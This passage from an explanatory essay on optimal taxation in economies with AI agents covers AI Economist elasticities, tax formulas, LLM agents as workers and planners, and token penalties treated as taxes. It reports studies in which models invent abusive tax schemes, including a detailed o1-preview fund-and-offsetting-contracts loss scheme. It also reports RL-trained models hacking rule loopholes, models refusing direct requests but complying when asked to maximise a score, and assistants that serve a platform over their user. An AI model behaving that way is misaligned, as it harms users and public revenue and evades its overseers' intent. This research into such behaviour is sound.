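We can't tell from the two numbers how much of the gap comes from interactions, because only 0.87 is a measured response. The value near 3 is the setting of e that gave the most welfare. The search could change only e in the formula, so any reason to prefer lower taxes would have pushed e up. The set-up suggests several such reasons besides interactions, though most of what follows is inference that Zheng and colleagues didn't test.

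One is the timing of income. Agents gain nothing by changing when they earn income under a flat tax, so the regression doesn't measure this response, but they could gain from it under the taxes from Saez's formula. A higher e reduces the gain. Suppose G is 0.2 in two brackets, and α is 0.5 in the lower one and 1.5 in the upper one. With e at 0.87, the formula sets rates of 65 and 38 percent, so an agent saves 27 coins by moving 100 coins of income from the lower bracket to the upper one. With e at 3, the rates are 35 and 15 percent, and the agent saves 20 coins.

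The timing of income also makes the formula overstate inequality. Zheng and colleagues applied it to a list of annual incomes, with a separate entry for each agent in each year. An agent that earns 10 coins one year and 390 the next therefore appears as one poor taxpayer and one rich one. The weights are proportional to 1/z, so the 10-coin year counts 39 times as much as the 390-coin year. The formula then sets higher taxes than the agents' long-run incomes justify, and a higher e offsets this.

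The shape of the income distribution also causes problems. Zheng and colleagues drew the agents' skills from a Pareto distribution but capped the highest values, so high incomes are rarer than in a true Pareto tail. They say this is why the formula's rates fall with income. The scarcity of high incomes also makes the formula's inputs unstable. The top bracket starts at 510 coins. With e at 0.87, if incomes in that bracket average 600 coins, a is 6.7 and the top rate is 15 percent. If they average 700 coins, a is 3.7 and the rate is 24 percent. In a population of four, one agent's good year could make that difference. Zheng and colleagues also tried to estimate a separate elasticity at each income level, but the estimates varied so much that training became unstable, so they used a single value for everyone.

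With so few agents, the main buyer of wood can also push down the price by buying less, but the formula assumes that no taxpayer affects prices. Consistent with this concern, the planner's lead over the formula shrank with ten agents, from 12 to 8.6 percent on equality times total income and from 8 to 2 percent on weighted utility. But the ten agents also had a larger map, so population size may not be the only cause.

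The measured elasticity is also surprisingly low. In the trading economy, an agent's utility is C^(1−η)/(1−η) − L, apart from a constant, where C is its coins and L its labour. Zheng and colleagues set η at 0.23. An isolated worker who received no transfers and always earned the same number of coins per unit of labour would have an elasticity of (1 − η)/η, or about 3.3, which is roughly four times the regression estimate.

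Scarcity probably explains much of the difference. Wood and stone grow back slowly, with a 1 percent chance at each step, so when one agent gathers less, it leaves more for the others. This makes total income less sensitive to tax than one agent's income would be, so this interaction favours a higher tax rate, even if others favour a lower one. The isolated worker's 3.3 is close to the search's 3, but that may be a coincidence, because the search's value includes many other effects.

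### A formula for taxpayers who affect one another

Economists have extended Saez's formula to cover the effect of one person's work on other people's pay. Sachs, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2019), in *Nonlinear Tax Incidence and Optimal Taxation in General Equilibrium*, treat each level of skill as a different kind of labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can replace one kind with another. When top earners work less, their labour becomes scarcer and better paid, while other people's wages fall. Similarly, when the builder in the trading economy buys fewer materials, their price falls and the gatherers lose income.

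With some rearranging, their formula for the best top rate is

τ = (1 − g)/(1 − g + a·e*), where e* = e/(1 − (a − 1)·e/σ).

This is Saez's formula with e* in place of e. If employers can replace one kind of labour with another perfectly, σ is infinite and e* equals e. Otherwise e* is larger and the best top rate is lower. In one of their examples, a is 2, e is 0.5, σ is 1.5 and g is zero, so e* is 0.75 and the rate falls from 50 to 40 percent. With a at 1.5 and e at 0.33, the rate falls only from 66 to 64 percent.

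The model also implies that a regression on flat taxes would measure e, not e*. A higher flat tax reduces everyone's labour by the same proportion, so no kind of labour becomes relatively scarcer and wages stay the same. Someone who searched for the best value to put into Saez's formula would get a higher number than the regression estimate, as Zheng and colleagues did.

The size of the difference depends on σ. If e is 0.87 and a is 1.5, e* is 3 when σ is about 0.6, the lower of the two values that Sachs and colleagues use for the United States. At their higher value, 3.1, e* is about 1.0. Interactions could therefore account for the whole gap or very little of it.

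The simulation's rules don't settle which value is closer. Every house needs one wood and one stone, which suggests a low σ, but a builder can gather both materials itself, which suggests a higher one. Sachs and colleagues find that the effects on revenue can be much smaller when workers can change tasks. In one calibration, the effect of a higher rate at $200,000 was about 30 percent as large as when workers couldn't change tasks.

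They also warn that their formula applies only when the government sets the whole tax schedule optimally. The effect of a single reform depends on the taxes already in place. If everyone faces the same rate, interactions don't change revenue, because income that shifts from one person to another is taxed at the same rate. If rates rise with income, a higher top rate raises more revenue than the standard calculation implies, because wages shift towards people in higher brackets. In the standard calculation for the United States, changes in behaviour lose the government 34 cents of each extra dollar that a higher rate at $200,000 would otherwise raise. Including interactions reduces the loss to 22 or 30 cents, depending on σ.

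If rates fall with income, the effect reverses and a higher top rate raises less revenue than expected. In the trading economy, Saez's formula mostly produced taxes with falling rates, so this result also supports Zheng and colleagues. But Sachs and colleagues' model has only one period, so it can't account for the timing of income.

### A formula for several periods

Badel and Huggett (2016), in *The Sufficient Statistic Approach*, offer a formula that covers both interactions and time. They argue that the usual formula is not valid in dynamic models, where people live through several periods. A young worker below the top threshold, for example, may respond to the top rate because she expects to pay it later. Their formula for the top rate that raises the most revenue is

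τ = (1 − a₂ε₂ − a₃ε₃)/(1 + a₁ε₁).

The term a₁ε₁ is the usual a·e for top earners. The term a₂ε₂ measures how the tax paid by everyone below the threshold responds to the top rate, and a₃ε₃ measures the response of other taxes that top earners pay, such as a consumption tax. If the last two terms are zero, the result is Saez's formula with g = 0.

In the trading economy, a₂ε₂ would include the tax lost when gatherers sell less wood. It would also include some of the effect of timing, because an agent that alternates its income may be above the threshold one year and below it the next. This economy has no other tax, so a₃ε₃ would be zero.

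With a₁ at 1.5 and ε₁ at 0.87, a₂ε₂ would have to be about 0.58 for lost revenue to explain the whole gap between the top rates of 43 and 18 percent. Each 1 percent fall in the share that top earners keep would then reduce the tax collected from everyone else by 0.58 percent of the income above the threshold. If the others pay 40 percent, their incomes would have to fall by more coins than the top earners' incomes do. That seems a lot for a side effect, so lost revenue probably explains only part of the gap. The rest would come from the harm to poorer agents and the formula's other problems.

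In a 2015 version of their paper, Badel and Huggett had already found a similar failure when they applied standard regression methods to simulated data from a model in which people build up skills over their lives. The methods underestimated the elasticity of top incomes, which would lead a government to set too high a tax rate. The error is in the same direction as in the AI Economist, but the cause must differ, because the building skills of the AI Economist's agents never change. With the correct elasticities, Badel and Huggett's formula accurately predicted the revenue-maximising rate, even when they calculated those elasticities at a tax rate far from it.

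For a planner that wants revenue, Badel and Huggett's formula is the better correction. It doesn't require an estimate of σ, and a researcher could measure the missing term by raising only the top rate, retraining the agents and recording everyone's tax. (In 2016, Badel and Huggett wrote that the literature had no estimates of either added elasticity for people.) The formula assumes that total income and revenue change smoothly with the tax rate, which may not hold if agents suddenly start or stop alternating their income. A planner that cares about poorer agents must also count the income they lose when the builder buys less, as Sachs and colleagues do.

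Adding these complications doesn't always lead to low top rates. Kindermann and Krueger (2022), in *High Marginal Tax Rates on the Top 1 Percent*, build a model with several generations, savings and changing wages. They find a case for high top rates even when people's willingness to work is very sensitive to tax, because the tax insures people against bad luck in their earnings.

### Does retraining escape the Lucas critique?

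The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy can fail to hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The elasticity of 0.87 is a small example. It describes how the agents respond to flat taxes, and it gave poor results when Zheng and colleagues used it to set a different kind of tax.

Zheng and colleagues write that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the agents and the planner adapt to each other. This is largely right within the simulation. The agents keep learning as the planner changes the tax, so the planner doesn't need an elasticity measured under an earlier policy. The results were also fairly consistent. By the paper's measure, the median distance between two tax schedules was 0.15 for repeated runs in the same setting and 0.57 for runs in different settings.

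The second figure also shows how much the best tax depends on the details of the economy. On some maps, water separates agents who can reach both wood and stone from those who can reach only stone. When the two most skilled agents could reach both materials, the planner taxed income between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than income below 84. When they could reach only stone, it taxed the higher range at higher rates. Like an elasticity, a tax schedule learned in one economy may therefore fail in another.

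The simulation would need the right preferences and production methods before anyone could use it to give advice about a real economy. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the agents' skills, labour costs and η so that incomes under American tax rates roughly matched those of 2018. Other combinations of these values might match the same incomes but produce different responses to a new tax. Lucas's objection applies again, because data from one tax system can't show which combination is right.

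Retraining also can't produce a response that the designers left out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the planner's advantage depends on the choice of welfare measure and on agents having no responses outside the modelled actions. The planner learned its taxes in an environment where agents couldn't hide income or move it into a company. If they could do either, the best tax schedule might be quite different, and further training in the original environment wouldn't reveal it.

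## How do language-model agents respond to taxes, and can they find loopholes?

Unlike the agents in the AI Economist, which began with no information about taxes and learned only from their reward, a language model was trained on tax codes, court cases and advice columns, so it may find ways to avoid a tax that the designers never considered. Most experiments have given it little chance to do so. In the simulated economies, the models mainly choose how much to work, and researchers have tested separately whether they can identify loopholes.

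### Language models as workers and planners

*LLM Economist* describes an economy in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, plays up to 100 workers. As in Mirrlees's model, a worker's income is skill multiplied by hours. At each step, the model chooses how many hours a week the worker works, from 0 to 100. Another copy acts as the planner. Once per tax year, usually 128 steps, it receives data on how incomes and welfare have changed and can raise or lower the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers.

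The workers and the planner improve by reading a record of their earlier choices and the results, without any retraining of the model during the experiment. After a tax change, the workers' utility levelled off within about 120 steps. With a tax year of 8 steps, the planner reached 62 percent of the best possible welfare, compared with 90 percent for a year of 128 steps. But the workers' prompts also include interpretations of the results. In one example, a worker reads that cutting its hours has reduced its utility, so it should work more than 10 hours. The 120 steps therefore partly reflect a search rule the researchers wrote, and a model without these hints might adapt faster or more slowly.

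With the seven American tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 percent over US rates, and a Saez schedule raised it by 114 percent. Saez's formula also raised welfare more in a simpler version with three brackets. According to the paper's abstract, however, the planner improves welfare "relative to Saez solutions", which contradicts these results.

But the comparison was uneven. With seven brackets, the researchers could not estimate a single elasticity, so they varied the rates around the planner's own schedule and kept the best result, which could hardly be worse than the planner's. With three brackets they did estimate elasticities, but again started from the planner's schedule. The formula may also have worked well there because these workers don't trade, which avoids the price effects that probably made the measured elasticity misleading in the AI Economist.

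The large gains over US rates depend on an unusual definition of utility. Each worker in the seven-bracket version has a persona with opinions about tax, and the model judges whether that person would be satisfied. The researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that being one bracket out of line halves utility. In one example, the model judges an entrepreneur earning $180,000 to be satisfied because the entrepreneur keeps 68 cents of the next dollar, above a target of 65 cents. So a small change in the rate can produce a large jump in welfare even if nobody changes their hours. The share of workers in each pre-tax income bracket stayed stable while the planner changed the rates. This suggests that hours responded little, although the brackets are too wide to show small changes.

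The workers could change their hours but could not hide income or take it in an untaxed form, so an elasticity from this economy would measure only the real response. In one version they could also vote for a new planner. With three workers, two kept electing each other and left the third about 25 percent worse off. No elasticity in Saez's formula includes voting for a lower tax on oneself.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months, using a Qwen model from Alibaba. The households chose how much to work and spend. The researchers scored each tax policy by multiplying equality by productivity, which they measured as average wealth. Over the long run, a planner that was also a language model scored higher than Saez's formula, US rates or no tax. The formula's rates fell as income rose, as in the AI Economist.

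Productivity was lowest without any tax, although in Mirrlees's model removing an income tax encourages people to work. Unemployment was above 10 percent without taxes and between 2 and 5 percent with them. Redistribution may have increased spending and employment, because wages and prices in this economy also depend on demand. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how the tax rate affected the households' willingness to work.

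### When an assistant chooses the hours

In both of these economies the model plays a person. Zhang and colleagues instead tested AI systems as assistants that choose hours for a worker. In each run, a model saw 27 options between 5 and 70 hours a week. For each option, it saw the worker's after-tax income, her fatigue, any shortfall below a basic need of $400 a week, and a score that combined them:

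S = c − F − 0.5·max(0, 400 − c),

where c is weekly after-tax income and F is fatigue. The researchers used five wage levels and tax rates of 10, 20 and 35 percent. A transfer kept the after-tax income from a 40-hour week the same at every tax rate, so the tax mainly changed how much an extra hour was worth.

The fatigue formula has a built-in elasticity of 0.33. For a worker whose income stays above $400, raising the tax rate from 10 to 35 percent lowers the number of hours that scores best by about 10 percent. An assistant that always picks the best-scoring option has the same elasticity as the worker it serves, apart from rounding to the nearest option.

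Two of the four treatments told the model to choose the highest score, either as the decision-maker or as a personal assistant. The models did so in 899 of 900 runs. The other two treatments, one mild and one aggressive, added a platform that wanted more completed work. Their prompts described task suggestions, urgent messages and rewards for activity. Here the models behaved very differently, although the scores were still on display:

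| Model | Runs with more hours than the best score | Runs with fewer hours | Runs at the best score | Average change in weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 0 | 711 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | 684 | −0.07 |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | 635 | −0.70 |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | 513 | +1.54 |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | 496 | +0.15 |

Qwen's average is close to zero because its large increases and cuts nearly cancel out. GPT-mini and Qwen mostly added hours for the two lowest-paid workers, while 55 of GLM's 65 cuts were to the highest-paid worker's hours.

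These differences can change the measured response to a tax. For the lowest-paid worker, GPT-mini added an average of 3.9 hours at a tax of 10 percent, 6.9 hours at 20 percent and 9.9 hours at 35 percent. This increase offset at least part of any cut in hours that her score called for as the tax rose. Qwen added 7.7 hours at 10 and 20 percent but only 0.2 at 35 percent, so raising the tax from 20 to 35 percent reduced her hours by 7.5 more than her score implied. A tax office would find a weak response to tax if GPT-mini chose her hours and a strong one if Qwen did, even though her preferences were the same. When results were averaged over the four lowest wage levels, only Qwen showed a clear link between the tax rate and the platform's influence, so the GPT-mini pattern may not extend beyond low-paid workers.

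The good results for faithful assistants also depended on seeing the score. In a follow-up, the models picked the right option in 89 of 89 valid answers when shown the score, but in only 26 of 90 when given the formula and left to do the arithmetic, although Claude ranked the options correctly in all 18 of its formula runs. When given only the income, fatigue and other raw figures, the models had no way to know the weights, and they picked the researchers' preferred option in 3 of 89 answers. Real workers have no table of scores, so an assistant that has to guess how much its user dislikes long hours could have a different elasticity from the user's, even if no platform influences it.

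### The same elasticity with different effects on welfare

When an AI assistant chooses how many hours a person works, Saez's assumption that people already choose what is best for them can fail. Zhang and colleagues prove that the government can't detect this failure from incomes and elasticities alone.

The proof uses workers whose skills range evenly from 1 to 2. In one economy, the assistant has each worker earn an amount equal to her skill, so everybody works one unit of time. In the other, it swaps the incomes of the lowest-skilled and highest-skilled quarters. A worker with a skill of 1.05 now earns 1.80 by working 1.71 units, and a worker with a skill of 1.80 earns 1.05. Both economies contain the same incomes. The assistant also lowers each income by the same amount in both economies when the tax on it rises, so the elasticities are equal too.

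The person who earns 1.80 works too much in both economies. With a 30 percent tax and the utility function from the proof, a small cut in her income raises her welfare by 0.80 per unit of income in the first economy and by 2.28 in the second. A tax increase that leads the assistant to reduce her work therefore helps her nearly three times as much in the second economy, but the tax records would look the same in both.

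The correction adds one quantity, χ, to the formula for rates below the top. It is the gain in workers' welfare from earning one more dollar, measured in dollars of public revenue, with more weight on those who respond more to the tax. When the assistant has people working too much, χ is negative. With G for the average welfare weight of people with higher incomes and α for the shape of the income distribution, as before, the best marginal rate is

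T′ = (1 − G − α·e·χ)/(1 − G + α·e).

If people choose their own hours well, χ is zero and the formula is the same as before. In the earlier example of an income of $100,000, the calculated rate was 49 percent. If the last dollar earned leaves workers 10 cents worse off, so that χ is −0.1, the rate rises to 54 percent. If another dollar would make them 10 cents better off, the rate falls to 44 percent. (These figures assume that nothing else in the formula changes.)

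The weighting matters because assistants may treat users differently. Suppose half the assistants make people work too much and the other half too little, by amounts that cancel out on average. If only the overworked respond to the tax, χ is negative and the best rate is higher. To measure χ, a government would need information that tax returns don't contain, such as how many hours people want to work, what their assistants recommended and how often people overruled those recommendations. Even rough limits on χ could be useful. If its highest plausible value is below zero, the government knows that people who work less because of the tax would benefit directly from doing so.

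The calculation also assumes the platform's behaviour stays the same. After a tax rise, a platform might send urgent messages more often to make up for the lost work, or less often because they had become less effective. Zhang and colleagues show that theory alone can't determine which it would do, so the elasticity could change whenever the platform changed its strategy.

### Can models find loopholes in tax law?

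All of these experiments concern hours of work. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests whether models can also help people move income out of the tax base, using 36 real American tax schemes. Most came from the Internal Revenue Service's public list of schemes it considers abusive. The public descriptions leave out details that a taxpayer would need, so a tax lawyer spent at least nine hours reconstructing and checking each scheme.

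One test was whether models could tell a plausible scheme from one that could not work. For each scheme, the researchers wrote a version with one step changed so that it would definitely fail. They then asked whether the scheme was at least "viable", which roughly matches the legal standard for avoiding penalties if a court later rejects it. The models judged most of the original schemes viable, but also many of the broken ones:

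| Model | Original schemes judged viable, out of 36 | Broken schemes judged viable, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 31 |

Anyone who relied on these answers would sometimes set up a scheme, lose in court and owe the tax. The tax base would fall at first, but the government would later recover some of the lost revenue.

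In another test, the researchers removed one step from a scheme and asked the model to supply it. The best models gave an equivalent step slightly more than half the time. In the hardest task, models were given the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and had to invent a whole scheme. The tax lawyer judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, compared with 7 of 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

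One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier example. The scheme uses a shared investment fund and a pair of financial contracts, one of which gains whatever the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90 percent of the fund, and one contract gains $100,000 while the other loses $100,000. The fund first sells the losing contract, which gives the taxpayer $90,000 of the loss. The other investors then add enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 percent, and the fund sells the winning contract. The taxpayer reports only $10,000 of the gain and has a net tax loss of $80,000, although the fund as a whole has lost nothing. Both sales happen in the same tax year, which avoids the rule Congress wrote to stop people from claiming such losses early.

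A program can also search for schemes systematically if the law is first turned into code. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, used language models to translate plain descriptions of companies and tax rules into code. A separate search program then tried different ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries and license a patent between them. The company had the same sales in every complete plan, so large differences in after-tax profit pointed to loopholes. The most profitable plans relied unusually often on two Dutch tax provisions that were part of the "Dutch sandwich", a well-known scheme for moving profits through the Netherlands to a tax haven such as Bermuda. The researchers had chosen a small set of laws that contained this loophole, so the result is weaker evidence that AI can find loopholes in a whole tax code.

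*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model would find loopholes without being asked to. The researchers rebuilt 32 real sets of rules, on subjects from airline tickets to bankruptcy, as they stood before lawmakers or companies closed known loopholes. A Qwen model read the rules and the scoring system and proposed a plan. Another model simulated the outcome and scored the plan, and the score served as the Qwen model's reward in reinforcement learning. Whenever a loophole succeeded, the researchers added a rule against it, so the model had to find another.

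By the end of training, the model's plans had exploited the loopholes behind 61 percent of the real-world fixes, and 80 percent of the fixes to rules on multinationals shifting profits between countries. The model had most of this ability before training, since the original version found 54 percent in the same number of attempts. Four other open-weight models found between 46 and 52 percent after training.

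When Liu and colleagues multiplied the point penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. A penalty deters behaviour that triggers it, and a plan that stays within the rules often doesn't trigger it. In the earlier evasion example, by contrast, a higher fine or a greater chance of an audit could stop an agent from hiding any income.

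The models often refused when the researchers directly asked them to find loopholes. They almost never refused when asked to get the highest score, even though their plans exploited the same kinds of loopholes. An AI company therefore can't rely on refusals to keep its models from helping people avoid tax.

### What this means for the cost of shifting

To use a new tax scheme, someone has to think of it, check that it is legal and carry it out. The tests suggest that AI has made thinking of schemes much easier but had not yet replaced expert checking in 2025. If about one draft in three works, as with o1-preview, a lawyer has to review about three drafts to find a good one. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models to grade the invented schemes, the models' grades agreed only weakly with the lawyer's, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.48 for the three strongest models.

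These scores probably understate what current systems can do. The models that invented the schemes date from 2024, and those that graded them date from 2024 and 2025. The larger models that reason before answering did clearly better than Llama at filling in missing steps, so later improvements in reasoning would probably raise these scores too. Liu and colleagues' 2026 results come from small open-weight models, not the strongest systems now available.

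Lower costs could spread tax avoidance to people with less money. Suppose a scheme saves 40 cents of tax on each dollar sheltered and costs $20,000 to set up, about what the law firms in Chetty's survey charged for a $1 million trust. It saves money only for someone who shelters more than $50,000. If AI cuts the setup cost to $2,000, that threshold falls to $5,000. The avoidance elasticity, e₂, could then rise mainly because more people use the scheme, and each new user might shelter a large amount at once.

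Governments can use the same tools. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 schemes with researchers at the Internal Revenue Service but published only five. Liu and colleagues suggest that lawmakers use trained models to test a rule before it takes effect. If governments closed loopholes as quickly as taxpayers found them, e₂ would not have to rise.

Closing loopholes as agents find them would be difficult. Liu and colleagues continued training for 100 rounds on five sets of rules and kept finding new loopholes, partly because many of the added rules blocked a plan's wording but not its underlying method. Their simulation also closed each loophole after one round, while a legislature can take years. Writing for the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, Michel (2026) reports in *Indicator deep dive* that requirements to disclose avoidance schemes are in decline, which would make new schemes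 harder for tax offices to spot. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, expects machines to find loopholes before lawyers do. The test results make that plausible, and taxpayers will probably benefit before governments can respond.

In these tests, the AI helps a person or company avoid a tax. The results are therefore better evidence about how AI will change people's and companies' elasticities than about how an agent would respond to a tax on its own tokens or reward.

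### Are the models imitating human taxpayers?

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, including a great deal about taxes. If a model works less after a tax rise in a simulation, it may be reproducing what people say they would do. The result would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it works for itself or for a company.

This objection is strong for *LLM Economist*, whose prompts give workers opinions about tax as well as jobs and ages. The entrepreneur's prompt includes the line "higher taxes feel like a punishment for success", while the teacher's describes taxes as a civic duty. The finding that simulated entrepreneurs are more sensitive to tax than teachers therefore mostly reflects the prompts. The households in *TaxAgent* also play people, although Wang and colleagues count their human-like, sometimes irrational decisions as an advantage. That is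 reasonable for predicting human behaviour, but it makes the results less useful for predicting what AI agents would do.

The objection is weaker for the experiment on hours. Zhang and colleagues asked the models to act as assistants, not to imitate a taxpayer. Faithful assistants responded to tax exactly as the displayed scores required, so human habits weren't needed to explain their choices. When the instructions conflicted, the five models moved in different directions, likely because of their later training, although they had probably learned from much of the same public text. Imitation may still have played a part, for example if GPT-mini gave low-paid workers more hours because people often give that advice.

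A related problem with the loophole tests is that the models may have read about the schemes. In Liu and colleagues' test using rules on drug patents, the model found loopholes in roughly the order in which American law had closed them, possibly because it had read the published history. But memory can't explain all the results. Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised the 36 schemes could have repeated them, yet both models failed on more than two-thirds.

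Liu and colleagues also tested how much the wording matters. They wrote 20 sets of rules with planted loopholes, then moved each one to an invented world with the same incentives. Without further training, the model found 44 percent of the loopholes in the realistic versions and 61 percent in the fictional ones over repeated attempts. After reinforcement learning, it found 52 percent in both. Models also refused direct requests for loopholes much more often in the realistic versions. This suggests that wording strongly affects a model's responses before training, but that its success after training depends mainly on the incentives. The evidence is limited to 20 pairs of rules, but it favours measuring elasticities on agents that have trained under the tax over asking a model what it would do.

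Whether a model imitates people matters most for predicting its response to a new tax. An agent that imitates people might reduce its activity when a charge is called a "tax" but ignore an equally large "service fee", whereas an agent that minimises its costs would treat the two alike. Human texts also contain few examples of anyone responding to a tax on tokens, so imitation gives especially little guidance on such a tax.

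## What sets the elasticity of an agent trained on a reward?

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning can penalize it directly by subtracting from its reward. The best-studied penalty is on the number of tokens. Researchers have trained many reasoning models with it because these models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and that text is expensive to produce. The penalty falls on the agent itself, unlike a token tax on a company, so these experiments are the nearest thing to evidence on how a taxed agent responds.

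### A penalty has the form of a tax

A common version of the reward, according to *Length Value Model* (2026), is the score on the task minus a fixed rate times the length. The tokens are the tax base, and the rate is a tax per token. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives the best length for a model with this reward. With Acc(L) for the chance of a correct answer after L tokens and λ for the charge per token, the model's expected reward is

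J(L) = Acc(L) − λ·L,

which is highest where

Acc′(L) = λ.

The model earns the most reward if it stops writing when one more token would raise its chance of being right by only as much as the penalty for that token.

A taxed worker's condition looks similar. In the model of human workers in Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), someone who earns w an hour and pays tax at rate τ on her earnings chooses her hours l so that

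l^(1/ε) = (1 − τ)·w·u′(c).

The left side is the effort of another hour of work. The right side is the after-tax pay for that hour, multiplied by the value of another dollar to someone who already consumes c. How strongly the worker responds to the tax depends on her tastes, namely how quickly she tires and how quickly extra money loses its value to her. The reasoning model's response depends on how quickly extra reasoning stops helping, which is determined by the problem and the model's ability.

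Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and is charged λ points per token, and its accuracy when it writes L tokens is Acc(L) = 0.9 − 100/L. The length that maximizes its expected reward is then 10/√λ. At a charge of one point per 10,000 tokens, the model should write 1,000 tokens and will be right 80 percent of the time. If the charge quadruples, it should write 500 tokens and will be right 70 percent of the time. The elasticity of length with respect to the charge is −0.5 at every rate.

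The response can be very different on an easy problem. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) points out that ordinary training gives a correct answer the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. So if accuracy stops rising after 300 tokens, training without a charge does not favor 300 tokens over 3,000. Even a tiny charge makes each token past 300 lower the reward, and a larger charge may reduce token use only a little more.

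A person may work more after a tax makes her poorer, which economists call an income effect. A model trained on J(L) has no income effect, because losing ten points doesn't make the next point worth more. Designers can add one by making each additional point worth less than the last, as Zheng and colleagues did in the AI Economist.

The condition also describes only where training should end up. *Length Value Model* notes that when the charge comes at the end of an answer, the training algorithm must trace its effect back through the whole text, while a charge on each token gives an immediate signal. Two models facing the same tax could therefore respond by different amounts after the same amount of training, even if they would eventually reach the same answer length.

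### All-or-nothing responses

If neither the reward nor the cost of an activity has any curvature, there is no best amount in the middle. Suppose an agent keeps 1 − τ points for each unit of taxed work, z, and each unit costs it k points of effort. Its reward is

(1 − τ − k)·z.

With k at 0.7, the agent should do as much work as it can at any tax below 30 percent and none at any tax above it. An economist who compared its work at 10 and 20 percent would find an elasticity of zero. With that elasticity, Saez's formula gives a top rate of 100 percent, at which the agent would do no work. The rate that raises the most revenue is just under 30 percent, but an economist couldn't find it from an elasticity measured only below or only above 30 percent.

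Moving income works the same way. If shifting a dollar to an untaxed channel always costs 5 cents, an agent that maximizes its income should move nothing when the tax is below 5 percent and everything when it is higher. The agent in the earlier evasion example, which hid either all of its income or none, had this kind of reward.

A varied population can make these jumps look smooth. If agents' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that works at tax rate τ is 1 − τ, and the elasticity of total work is 1. Saez's formula would then give the right rate for a flat tax, 50 percent. But this elasticity comes from the spread of costs, and each agent still jumps. Copies of one model doing the same task would have nearly the same cost, so they might all stop at once.

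Unfinished training can also smooth the response to a tax, because a partly trained agent still chooses the worse option some of the time. An elasticity measured at that stage partly reflects how fast the agent learns.

### An AI taxpayer that never changes its spending share

Korinek and Lockwood consider a distant future in which an AI responds to tax in the opposite way. It owns all the capital in the economy, K, and decides how much to invest. Each year it has A·K to divide up, where A includes surviving capital as well as new output. It spends d·K on purposes of its own, which the government can't tax and which do people no good. The government takes a share τ of the rest for people to consume, and the AI reinvests what is left:

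next year's K = (1 − τ)·(A − d)·K.

The AI's utility each year is the logarithm of its spending, discounted by a factor of γ per year. It therefore spends the same share of its resources, d/A = 1 − γ, whatever the tax. A higher tax lowers the return on investment, which is a reason to spend more now, but it also leaves the AI poorer later, which is a reason to save. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel exactly.

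People in the model also have logarithmic preferences, with a discount factor β. A higher tax gives them more to consume today but slows the growth of the capital they will tax later. Leaving out terms that the tax doesn't affect, their lifetime welfare is

ln(τ)/(1 − β) + β·ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)².

This is highest when τ = 1 − β, or about 4 percent if β is 0.96. The AI's own discount factor and productivity don't affect this rate.

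The tax takes a larger share of growth than its rate suggests, because it applies to surviving capital as well as new output. If the AI's capital would grow by 20 percent in a year without the tax, from 100 units to 120, a 4 percent tax takes 4.8 units, or 24 percent of the growth.

Korinek and Lockwood also calculate a rate of about 11 percent, with the same 20 percent growth and β but an elasticity of substitution over time of 0.5 instead of 1. The lower elasticity means people are less willing to trade consumption in one year for consumption in another. Because they expect to be much richer later, they want more of the gains now. The higher rate takes a little under two-thirds of the growth. The AI's preferences are the same in both calculations, so the gap between 4 and 11 percent comes only from people's preferences.

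The AI's preferences matter just as much. Let s be the AI's own elasticity of substitution over time. Under the formula behind the 11 percent figure, the share of resources the AI invests is proportional to (1 − τ)^(s−1), so the elasticity of that share with respect to 1 − τ is s − 1. It is zero in the logarithmic case, where s is 1, and it is 1 if s is 2. If s is 0.5, the elasticity is −0.5, so the AI invests more as the tax rises. As s grows without limit, the AI's objective becomes linear and the all-or-nothing response returns. With 20 percent growth, the AI would then put off all its spending at any tax below 16.7 percent and spend everything immediately at any tax above that. Nothing in the model explains why an AI would have logarithmic preferences, and developers could train one on a very different objective.

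Even in the logarithmic case, the tax base shrinks. Each year the government takes capital that the AI would have reinvested, so after ten years a 4 percent tax leaves the base about a third smaller. The elasticity of the base is 10 after ten years and 20 after twenty, although the AI never changes the share it spends. A researcher who measured only the base would mistake this for a very strong change in behaviour.

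The model leaves out hiding and moving capital. Suppose the AI could hide capital from the government for 2 percent of its value each year. Its logarithmic preferences determine how much it saves but not where it keeps the savings, so it would hide all of them once the tax passed 2 percent. The government could then charge no more than half the recommended rate. The AI's spending is also untaxed, so if it could build a data centre and report the cost as spending on its own purposes, it would avoid the tax and still add to its capital.

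Weinzierl raises a more basic objection in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), asking why an AI that people no longer control would let them tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's model also fits a world where a few people own the AI and already consume nearly as much as they want. A government could more plausibly tax those owners, and Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the corporate income tax could be a starting point. But the owners could then shift profits the way companies do now.

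### Rewards for what can be measured

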